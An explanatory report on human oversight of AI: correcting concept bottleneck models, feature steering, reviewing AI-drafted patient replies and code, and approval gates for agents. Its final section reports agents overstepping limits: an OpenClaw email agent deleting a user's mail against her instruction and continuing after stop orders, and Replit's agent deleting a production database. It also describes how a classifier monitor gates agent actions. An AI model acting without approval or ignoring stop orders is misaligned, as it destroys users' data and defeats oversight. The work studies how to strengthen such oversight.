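The model consists of an encoder g, which turns the input x into a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a predictor f, which turns that list into a label, ŷ = f(ĉ). In a concept intervention, the user replaces some of the values to give a corrected list c̃, and the software reruns only the predictor to get a new label, ỹ = f(c̃).

Suppose a hypothetical mail filter uses three concepts to judge whether an email is fraudulent: time pressure (a), a problem alert (b) and a routine business tone (c). Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the predictor computes

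score = −1 + 2a + b − 1.5c

The function σ from the section on reward models converts the score into a probability of fraud. The mailbox user receives an email saying that her newspaper payment has failed and that she must enter her card details before midnight. The encoder detects the problem alert and the routine tone but misses the time pressure, so the values are (0, 1, 1). The score is −1.5 and the probability of fraud is 0.18, so the filter labels the email legitimate. When she sets a to 1, the score rises to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, so the filter changes the label to fraudulent.

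That correction always adds 2 to the score, which multiplies the odds of fraud by about 7.4. Whether the label changes depends on the other values. If she also decides that a failed payment isn't a "problem alert" and sets b to 0, the score falls to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. The filter then labels the email legitimate again, although she has correctly pointed out the time pressure.

### Three ways to train the two parts

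The idea of predicting through named attributes is older, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave it its current name and form. They take an ordinary neural network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train those units to match labels supplied by people. They compare three training methods:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and, separately, teaches f to predict the label from the true concept values.
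- Sequential training teaches g first and then trains f on the values that g predicts, including its mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ lets the concept values drift from their intended meaning if that improves the label.

The training method affects how well corrections work. An independently trained predictor learns from true values, so a corrected list resembles its training data. The other two methods train the predictor on the encoder's output, so a list of true values may not resemble the data it was trained on.

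Koh and colleagues tested the models on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and a severity grade from 0 to 3, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes. Without any corrections, the errors were:

| Training | X-rays: typical error in grades | Birds: share of species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
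| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

They then simulated corrections with an oracle, a program that supplies the true value of any concept. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in grading X-rays from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model did best, although without corrections it had done slightly worse than the other two bottleneck models. One joint model with a very small λ became slightly less accurate when the oracle replaced its concept values with the true ones.

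Corrections also helped on the birds, but the test conditions favoured them. The oracle never made a mistake and answered for a whole group of attributes at once, such as every possible wing colour. Koh and colleagues had also used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same attributes, so a correction gave information about the species as well as the photograph. They say more careful studies with people would be needed to show whether a radiologist and a model do better together.

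### Which value to check first

Nobody will check 112 attributes for every photograph. A simple way to choose which values to check is to multiply the chance that a value is wrong by the amount its correction would move the score. In the mail filter, suppose the encoder has a 5% chance of being wrong about time pressure and a 40% chance of being wrong about tone. The products are 0.05 · 2 = 0.1 for time pressure and 0.4 · 1.5 = 0.6 for tone, so the filter should ask about tone, even though time pressure has the larger weight.

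In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) approximate the predictor with a few small decision trees. For each input, their method ranks combinations of up to three concepts, putting first those whose contribution varies most between the possible labels. On bird photographs with changed backgrounds, simulated corrections to seven combinations brought the tree model to the accuracy that a linear predictor reached after 30. Without corrections, the trees were less accurate than the original predictor on ordinary bird photographs (75.9% versus 79.8%).

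The method also works on text. A restaurant review praised the food and service but complained about loud music, and the model predicted five stars when the reviewer had given four. It had relied heavily on "customer expectations", which the review didn't mention. The tree method included that concept in its first recommendation, and correcting it fixed the rating. For this test, three doctoral students labelled the concepts in a small set of texts that the model had got wrong. Corrections couldn't make a right prediction wrong, so the test shows how quickly a person might fix known errors but not what would happen if people checked every prediction.

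A person may also be worse than the model at judging a particular concept. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to decide which values to pass to a person. Each prediction costs 1 if the model gets it wrong. Each question costs a fixed amount λ (not the λ of joint training), plus 1 if the person gets it wrong. The cheapest policy is therefore to ask when

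P(person right) − P(model right) > λ

If the person is right 80% of the time and the model 70%, the model should defer to the person when λ is 0.05 but not when it is 0.15. For one photograph of a sparrow, the trained model deferred on five of the 112 attributes, including some partly hidden by grass or the bird's posture.

In their test on birds, Pugnana and colleagues simulated people who made mistakes about attributes, based on how uncertain the original annotators had been. Letting the system pass attributes to these people gave no advantage over letting it ask only for the species. The simulated people always knew the species, so with a low λ the system scored nearly 100% by handing them almost every photograph. The gains that Koh and colleagues found with an oracle may therefore not carry over to people who misjudge attributes.

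### Hidden information in the concept values

A concept's value can carry information that the concept's name does not suggest. Suppose an encoder gives "red wing" a value of 0.31 for one species and 0.33 for another, although neither has red wings. A predictor trained on those values can learn to separate the species by the second decimal place, while a user reads both values as "probably not red". If she sets the value to 0, she is right about the wing, but she also removes the difference the predictor was using, and its answer may get worse. Researchers call this leakage. It may be why the joint model with a small λ did worse after the oracle corrected it.

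High accuracy is not evidence that a model's concept values match their labels. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a linear predictor can do well even when the weights leading to the concepts are random, if there are enough concepts. The predictor learns to compensate for the random weights. In such a model, correcting the value for "striped chest" would change a number unrelated to stripes.

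One remedy is to limit how much the concept values reveal about the input beyond what the label requires. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalize this extra information during training and report less leakage and more reliable interventions. On bird photographs, the penalty raised the accuracy of one jointly trained model from 70.8% to 72.7%. They claim consistent improvement, but their results on animal photographs include drops in accuracy, such as from 83.6% to 82.3% for one model.

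Other developers deliberately let the model use information beyond its listed concepts, because a short list may not be enough to identify the label. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) kept only a quarter of the bird concepts. A plain bottleneck model then identified 56% of the birds, and a concept embedding model identified 74%. The concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers that can also hold other details of the image.

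Those other details remain after a correction, which can make the model less accurate when the input differs from the training data. If an X-ray is noisy but still readable, a doctor can see a bone spur and correct the value, but the model also uses details that it computed from the noise. In simulations with noisy photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the embedding model stayed much less accurate than on clean photographs, even after they corrected every concept. They named this problem leakage poisoning. A plain bottleneck model ended at the same accuracy on both sets of photographs, because its predictions depended only on the corrected concepts.

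Their own model, MixCEM, represents each state of a concept, present or absent, by a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

concept vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) · image part

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty. At p = 0.5, H is 1 and the image part disappears. At p = 0.9, H is about 0.47 and 53% of the image part remains. The design relies on the model being less certain about unusual inputs, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed with noisy photographs. If the model were confident but wrong, the misleading details would still get through.

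MixCEM matched the embedding model on the reduced set of bird concepts and responded much better to corrections on noisy images, but it did not always regain the accuracy it had on clean images. It also can't help when the noise is too bad for the expert to recognise the concept. As in the tests by Koh and colleagues, the correct values came from the dataset.

### What people do with the controls

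Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave two groups of people controls for changing a model's concepts. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with a model that was right about 70% of them. Seven of the twelve changed at least one concept. These seven diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the other five.

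In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Of the 52 who could change the model's concepts, such as the total value of their cards, 23 did. Moves agreed with the model's suggestions 86.7% of the time when a player had changed a concept and 77.1% of the time otherwise. Changing concepts did not significantly improve accuracy, and Furby and colleagues see signs of over-trust. The higher agreement could have another explanation. The measure counted agreement with the model's suggestion before, during or after the changes, so it would include a player who adjusted the values until the model suggested the move they already wanted.

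Furby and colleagues classed about two-thirds of the changes in the blackjack study as exploration rather than correction, in which players moved a slider back and forth to see what would happen. This helps explain why the changes often failed to improve the model's own answer. In the skin study, however, the changes generally made the concept values more accurate without improving the accuracy of the model's diagnosis. The doctors and the model apparently gave the concepts different weights.

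In a much larger test, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) analysed the decisions of 705 online participants in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as time pressure and operational tone. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using features such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

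The researchers assigned participants to work alone, see only the model's label, see the label and six concepts, or see both and be able to switch concepts on and off.

| Support | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Letting people edit the concepts raised their accuracy by at most one percentage point over just showing them the concepts. With emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, and no kind was clearly better than the others. With birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone. Seeing the concepts also helped people resist the model's mistakes. When the model misjudged an email, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared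 with 55% for those who saw only the label.

People with the editing controls used them more often on concepts the model had wrong. They switched 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones in the bird study, and 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the right ones with emails. These figures are the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f for single concepts, and they suggest why editing was less useful for emails. If an encoder got 20 of 100 concept values wrong, people editing at the bird rates would fix 6.6 errors and introduce 4. At the email rates, they would fix 4.4 and introduce 7.2, leaving more errors than before. People can disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone", so some of the introduced errors may reflect a different reading of the concept.

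People judged 82% of emails correctly when they changed a concept and 83% when they did not. For birds, the figures were 88% and 79%. The bird result is the most favourable in the study, but participants chose when to intervene, and more careful participants may both intervene more often and look harder at the picture. About a third of those with the editing controls never used them (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study).

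When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never used the controls, accuracy in the editable bird group rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the label. They acknowledge that self-selection may explain part of the difference, but consider it unlikely to explain all of it because the same exclusion in the email study produced no comparable gain.

The reply is somewhat persuasive, but being careful may matter more with birds, where a close look at the photograph can reveal the answer. Excluding passive participants from only one group also undoes the random assignment, and the p-value of 0.049 is barely below the usual threshold. Researchers could settle the question by requiring a random half of the participants to check each concept before answering.

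The bird study also lost more people from some groups than others. The researchers excluded 209 of 551 recruits, most of them for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed these checks, 130 were working without support and only nine had editable concepts. The researchers assigned later recruits to the groups that needed more people. The results were the same among the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned at random, but that analysis does not correct for the uneven exclusions.

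Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups that had support. On one question, whether the system could do the task better than a human novice, people who used the editing controls gave lower ratings than people who saw only the label. Bogani and colleagues suggest that noticing wrong concepts lowered these ratings. They conclude that editable concepts help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and users take part. But the two studies differ in both task difficulty and how easy the concepts were to identify, so they cannot show which mattered.

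### Steering features in a language model

A language model that developers trained in the ordinary way has no list of named concepts to correct. It does have activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and feature steering changes those. If h is the list of activations at one layer and v is a direction associated with a trait, such as formality, the software replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

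as the model generates each token. A positive α strengthens the trait, a negative one weakens it, and its size sets how strongly.

Researchers can find v by running the model on formal and informal texts and subtracting one set's average activations from the other's. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction and a strength, zᵢ, and researchers name it by looking at texts where zᵢ is high. To steer with a feature, they change its strength and leave the others alone.

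Steering can also change traits it was not meant to change. If a later part of the model measures another trait along direction w, steering shifts that measurement by α(v · w), where v · w is the overlap between the two directions. With α = 4 and an overlap of 0.3, the shift is 1.2. A larger α increases both the intended effect and the side effect, and if α is large enough, the text stops making sense.

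A feature's name is also less reliable than the name of a concept developers trained the model to compute. Koh and colleagues tried to read bird attributes from the activations of an ordinary network and got 9% wrong, compared with 3% for their bottleneck models. They add that even an accurate reading would not show how to change one concept without changing others.

Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), an early case study, examined how steering affected social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate steering could shift the model's answers without much loss of ability, but stronger steering made it less capable. Some features also affected kinds of bias other than the ones they were named for.

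*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared steering methods on two small Gemma models. A language model judged whether each reply contained the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and a reply that failed completely on any of the three got an overall score of zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat all the steering methods, and steering with sparse autoencoders was not competitive. So for a user who wants a more formal email, writing "make it formal" is easier than steering the model and more likely to work.

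*SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) later narrowed the gap. It separates features that respond to a topic in the input from features that change the output. Choosing features that change the output made steering with sparse autoencoders two to three times as effective by the paper's measure. A feature's label often describes the texts that activate it, so a user who picks a feature by its label may choose one that has little effect on the output.

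### Language models with editable concepts

Developers can also build concepts into a language model from the start, as Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues did in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). Their text generator has units for named concepts, which a user can raise or lower. It also has unnamed units, because a few concepts can't hold everything needed to write a sentence. Like the extra image details in a concept embedding model, the unnamed units could contain information about a named concept that the user's changes don't affect, so training penalises them for containing it.

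Sun and colleagues used an automatic classifier to test whether raising a concept changed the text as intended. This measures how well the model's output matches a setting, but not whether a person reading a faulty draft would know which concept to change.

Ordinary users have tested editable concepts in systems that classify or select text. The largest test is the email study by Bogani and colleagues. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier document recommender in which participants edited the concepts that represented their interests. After the edits, its recommendations were 20% to 47% more accurate than with the initial values. Those users were correcting a description of themselves, so they had better information than the system.

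At least one small trial has tested feature steering with users. For *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), Bo, Xu and colleagues had 14 people try three chat interfaces that steered replies towards their preferences. Participants preferred different interfaces, depending on how much they valued control, ease of use and transparency. The trial concerned matters of taste, so it does not show whether people can use steering to correct a factual mistake.

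## Reviewing and editing finished drafts

A person who edits a finished draft needs no access to the model's reasoning or activations. If she edits an email, for example, it goes out as she left it. Every correction takes effect, so c is 1 in the formula for the gain from stepping in. The gain then depends only on how many drafts are faulty, how many of the faults she fixes and how often she spoils a sound draft.

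### How a draft anchors its reviewer

A doctor who starts from a draft reply to a patient may only ask whether it needs changing, without working out what the patient needs, as they would have to when writing from scratch. This pull of a first suggestion on later judgement, called anchoring, can do particular harm when a draft reads well but addresses the wrong problem, because nothing in the text prompts the doctor to think of the right one.

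The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms after showing them suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

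The effect may differ in size for drafted letters, because a letter makes several claims that a doctor can check, whereas a suggested rating is a single value. According to the review, fluent, confident text plausibly makes people even more likely to defer, but the studies it covers did not test this directly.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how physicians review full drafts in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, which they could edit before sending. Four replies contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach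 bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 physicians missed the error in each of four faulty AI drafts. On average, the physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Together, these figures imply that at least four physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in.

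The physicians' opinions of the drafts did not reflect this. Nineteen considered them helpful, 18 trustworthy and 15 safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

The study was small and used fictitious patients. Doctors might notice more when they know the patient, or less when they have a full inbox at the end of the day.

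### What an unedited draft can mean

Leaving a draft alone is often the right decision. In a 2024 study, radiation oncologists reviewed GPT-4's replies to 100 hypothetical questions about cancer. HIT Consultant (2024) reports that nearly 60% of the replies needed no editing. But the physicians judged 7% unsafe if left unedited, according to Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*.

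The number of drafts a reviewer leaves unedited is a poor measure of how carefully they read. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and two reviewers each leave 60% of the sound drafts unchanged. The careless reviewer also leaves 40% of the faulty drafts unchanged, roughly as in the simulation, while the careful reviewer leaves 5%. Their totals are still similar, at 580 and 545 unedited drafts.

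| Reviewer | Sound drafts sent unedited | Faulty drafts sent unedited | Share of all drafts unedited | Faulty share of unedited drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 540 | 40 | 58.0% | 6.9% |
| Careful | 540 | 5 | 54.5% | 0.9% |

The careless reviewer sends eight times as many faulty drafts unedited, but a manager who looked only at editing rates could hardly tell the two reviewers apart. To see the difference, the manager would have to plant errors in drafts or have someone check a sample of sent messages against the patients' records.

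Editing rates also depend on personal habits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined visit notes drafted by software that listens to the consultation. Among the 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. But individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty may explain part of that range, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine). A low editing rate may mean that the drafts are excellent or that the physician is only skimming them.

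### Drafts in hospital use

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. For each patient message, the clinician saw a GPT-4 draft and chose to start from it or from a blank reply. They started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but often replaced nearly all of it. Only about a quarter of all replies kept a substantial part of the draft, which the researchers defined as a word match of at least 10%.

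| How the clinician replied | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From the draft, nearly all replaced | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| From the draft, 10% or more kept | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

These are medians, so the first two columns don't add up to the third. Clinicians who kept part of the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading first, and their total time did not differ significantly from that of clinicians who started from a blank page. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each row may differ in difficulty.

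The extra reading also gives clinicians a chance to catch errors, so a hospital that wants drafts to save time has an incentive to shorten the step that makes them safe. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of safe use, but they measured how much clinicians changed and how long it took, and didn't check whether the sent replies were correct. The software prevented clinicians from sending a draft straight away, but this doesn't ensure that they read it carefully.

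Adoption was lower at a large New York health system. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 staff, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The drafts shortened turnaround by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds per message according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. However, the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply. According to TechTarget, the researchers estimated that reading a draft along with the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone.

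The time staff spend reading unused drafts can easily cancel the time they save by using others. If they read every draft, use one in five, and take 10 seconds to read each, then each draft they use has to save 50 seconds of writing to make up for the reading time.

Other hospitals have seen similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. Live pilots showed low adoption, a nearly universal need for edits and inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. In an early pilot described in *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout*, reply times did not change, but physicians' score on a workload questionnaire fell from 61.31 to 47.26. The score may have fallen because drafts spare doctors the effort of finding words, or because doctors check less. A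 workload questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations.

More recent work has used larger samples and newer models. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. The researchers built a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies, and Dartmouth reports that mistakes in the drafts can take up doctors' time.

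In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the hospital's records software scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the GPT-4.1 and Gemini drafts to take less effort to edit. Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time or patient outcomes, and they say their study did not establish clinical safety.

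Better drafts could make patients safer on average even if doctors became worse at reviewing them. If 7% of drafts are unsafe and doctors catch a third of those, 4.7% of the replies they send are unsafe. If a newer model reduces the unsafe share to 2% and doctors stop catching anything, 2% of the replies are unsafe, but the doctors' approval no longer adds any protection.

### Reviewing code written by AI

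Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before anyone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technical chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, AI tools had written about 90% of the company's pull requests.

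| Measure | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. This figure includes company-wide trends, and the researchers' main estimate of the gain within individual developers is 1.46 times. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

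He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. These figures show that the extra code was mostly going into use and are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they are poor evidence that reviewers were still catching faults.

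A merge rate measures how often changes pass review, so it stays high if reviewers approve everything. A revert rate counts only problems that someone notices. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed changes are faulty and reviewers approve all the sound ones. At first, reviewers stop six faulty changes and let four through, and developers later find and revert two of those. When reviewers have less time, they stop only two and let eight through. Developers, who now have much more code to watch, again find and revert two. The merge rate rises from 94% to 98% and the revert rate stays at about 2%, but the number of faults left in the code triples from two to six.

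The number of problems can also grow while the rate stays steady. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. They found no sign that authors followed AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes. They acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more human comments after the company set its target. The decline in review therefore seems to come from the volume of work rather than from reviewers checking AI-written code less closely.

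Evidence from public projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI tool closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. But the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits AI-written code than on how reviewers treat it.

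### Drafts that change the editor's view

A reviewer can accept a sentence because it says what she already thought, or because reading it persuaded her. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether a writing assistant could persuade its users in this way. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an assistant the researchers had configured to argue for one side. Everyone then answered a survey about their own attitudes, and 500 independent judges assessed the opinions in the posts.

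The assistant shifted both the opinions people expressed in their posts and their survey answers. The shift in the survey matters because people might keep an assistant's sentence in a post just to finish sooner, without agreeing with it. The assistant made suggestions while people wrote, so the experiment does not show how strongly a finished draft would affect someone who only reviews it. The survey came straight after the writing task, so it also can't show whether the change lasts.

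This makes an edited text an uncertain record of what its editor wanted. Suppose the mailbox assistant's email cancels a user's newspaper and adds that she would be happy to switch to a cheaper digital edition. She fixes the date and leaves that sentence in. She may have wanted the digital edition all along, missed the sentence, or come to like the idea on reading it. A system that learns from her edits would record the same preference in all three cases. Asking her afterwards whether the email reflects her wishes would reveal an oversight, but not whether she wanted the digital edition before she read the draft.

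### Ways to catch more errors, and their cost in time

Human review works well on some kinds of draft. The review *For the record* reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks odd on the page, which may be why these reviewers did much better than the physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find. It also cites a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note.

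In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some drafts directly and changed others by giving the model instructions. Direct editing was precise but took more effort than giving instructions, which introduced errors. A doctor who gives instructions therefore has to reread the whole answer, because the model may have changed something that was right.

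Better displays can help reviewers catch more errors without taking more time, as Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues found with their interactive solutions to school mathematics problems. A hospital could show the patient's medicines and test results beside the draft. This would make a misspelled medicine easier to spot, but it might not help a doctor who has already accepted that the child has a stomach bug.

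Asking the doctor for her own view before she sees the draft addresses anchoring more directly. It also records what she thought beforehand, which would help separate her wishes from the draft's influence. If she wrote a full reply first, the draft would save no writing time. A short note, such as "possible clot, needs to be seen today", would take a few seconds and give her something to compare with the draft.

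Close review had become a bottleneck at the company studied by He and colleagues. Before output rose, 90% of merged pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company regained its overall speed by sending fewer changes through close review.

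## Approving the plans and actions of AI agents

A person can review an email draft before sending it, but an agent may delete files, spend money or send messages long before it finishes its task. Someone who reviews only the final result can be too late to stop them. Developers therefore put approval gates between the agent's proposed actions and the tools that carry them out.

### From a proposed tool call to a decision

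Before an AI mailbox assistant's tool call runs, the software checks it against rules set by the developer or the user. A call to search the mailbox might match an "allow" rule and run at once. A call to delete mail permanently might match a "never" rule, in which case the software would refuse it. If no rule allows or forbids the call, the user sees a permission prompt and approves, edits or rejects it.

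Wang and colleagues say that one coding task, such as restructuring a program's login code, can trigger dozens of approval prompts, because each file change, command and request to another service needs an answer.

Some systems add an automated check between fixed rules and human approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Rules allow actions that change nothing, such as reading files, and edits inside the project, which a programmer can review later. A separate language model checks the rest. It first gives a quick yes or no, erring towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

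One case the check should block resembles the mailbox example. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the user had never named that job. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the person.

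### Plans, single actions and wider access

Gates differ in how much one approval covers:

| What the person approves | How often they decide | What they see | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | Once or a few times per task | The intended steps in plain language | Details that the agent settles later, such as which receipt it uses |
| A single action | Up to hundreds of times per session | A command or tool call | Its effects, and its relation to earlier steps |
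| Wider access | Rarely, but with lasting effect | A folder, a tool or a type of command | Every later use of that access |

Even products of the same kind ask about different things. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared how six coding agents treat their built-in file tools:

| Product | Changing files inside the project | Using files outside it |
|---|---|---|
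| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses changes |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses |

An agent's access tends to widen over time. An approval prompt may offer an answer such as "yes, and don't ask again", which turns one approval into a standing rule. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of 21 production systems limited an agent's scope and 14 had written rules, but none had a principled way to narrow access after a user had widened it. Replit's agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025, which they attribute to settings that gave the agent write access to live data during development work.

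Many Claude Code users have given it considerably more freedom to act without their approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

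Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Participants were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access and were stricter about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. How carefully they checked also depended on trust and time pressure. The researchers recommend that prompts distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. For example, if the mailbox user rejects an email to the publisher, she may want a different email or may want the assistant to use the publisher's website instead.

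Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's progress at points during a task rather than only at the end. This preference doesn't show that the extra checkpoints caught more errors.

### Why the software has to enforce the gate

A user can also ask the model to wait for approval. That instruction is only text in the model's context, so nothing stops the model from acting without approval.

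In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, described losing control of an email agent built with OpenClaw, open-source software that ran on her own computer. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began removing emails without asking. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and ended its processes.

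Yue says that the size of the inbox triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a full context with a shorter summary, and that the summary left out her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes the same mechanism. Because the emails filled the context, the instruction was most likely to be lost when the agent had the most emails to delete.

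Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the agent told Yue that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. It also told her that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just restated the rule and the model could simply have agreed.

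Afterwards the agent wrote the rule into a memory file that survives compaction. This addresses the loss of the instruction, but the model could still ignore it. If the software had held every delete call until Yue confirmed it, the agent could not have emptied the inbox without her approval, even if it lost or ignored her instruction. Software can also handle stop orders instead of leaving them to the model. According to Tom's Hardware, other users told Yue that OpenClaw's software recognises a plain "stop" message, but she had worded her orders differently.

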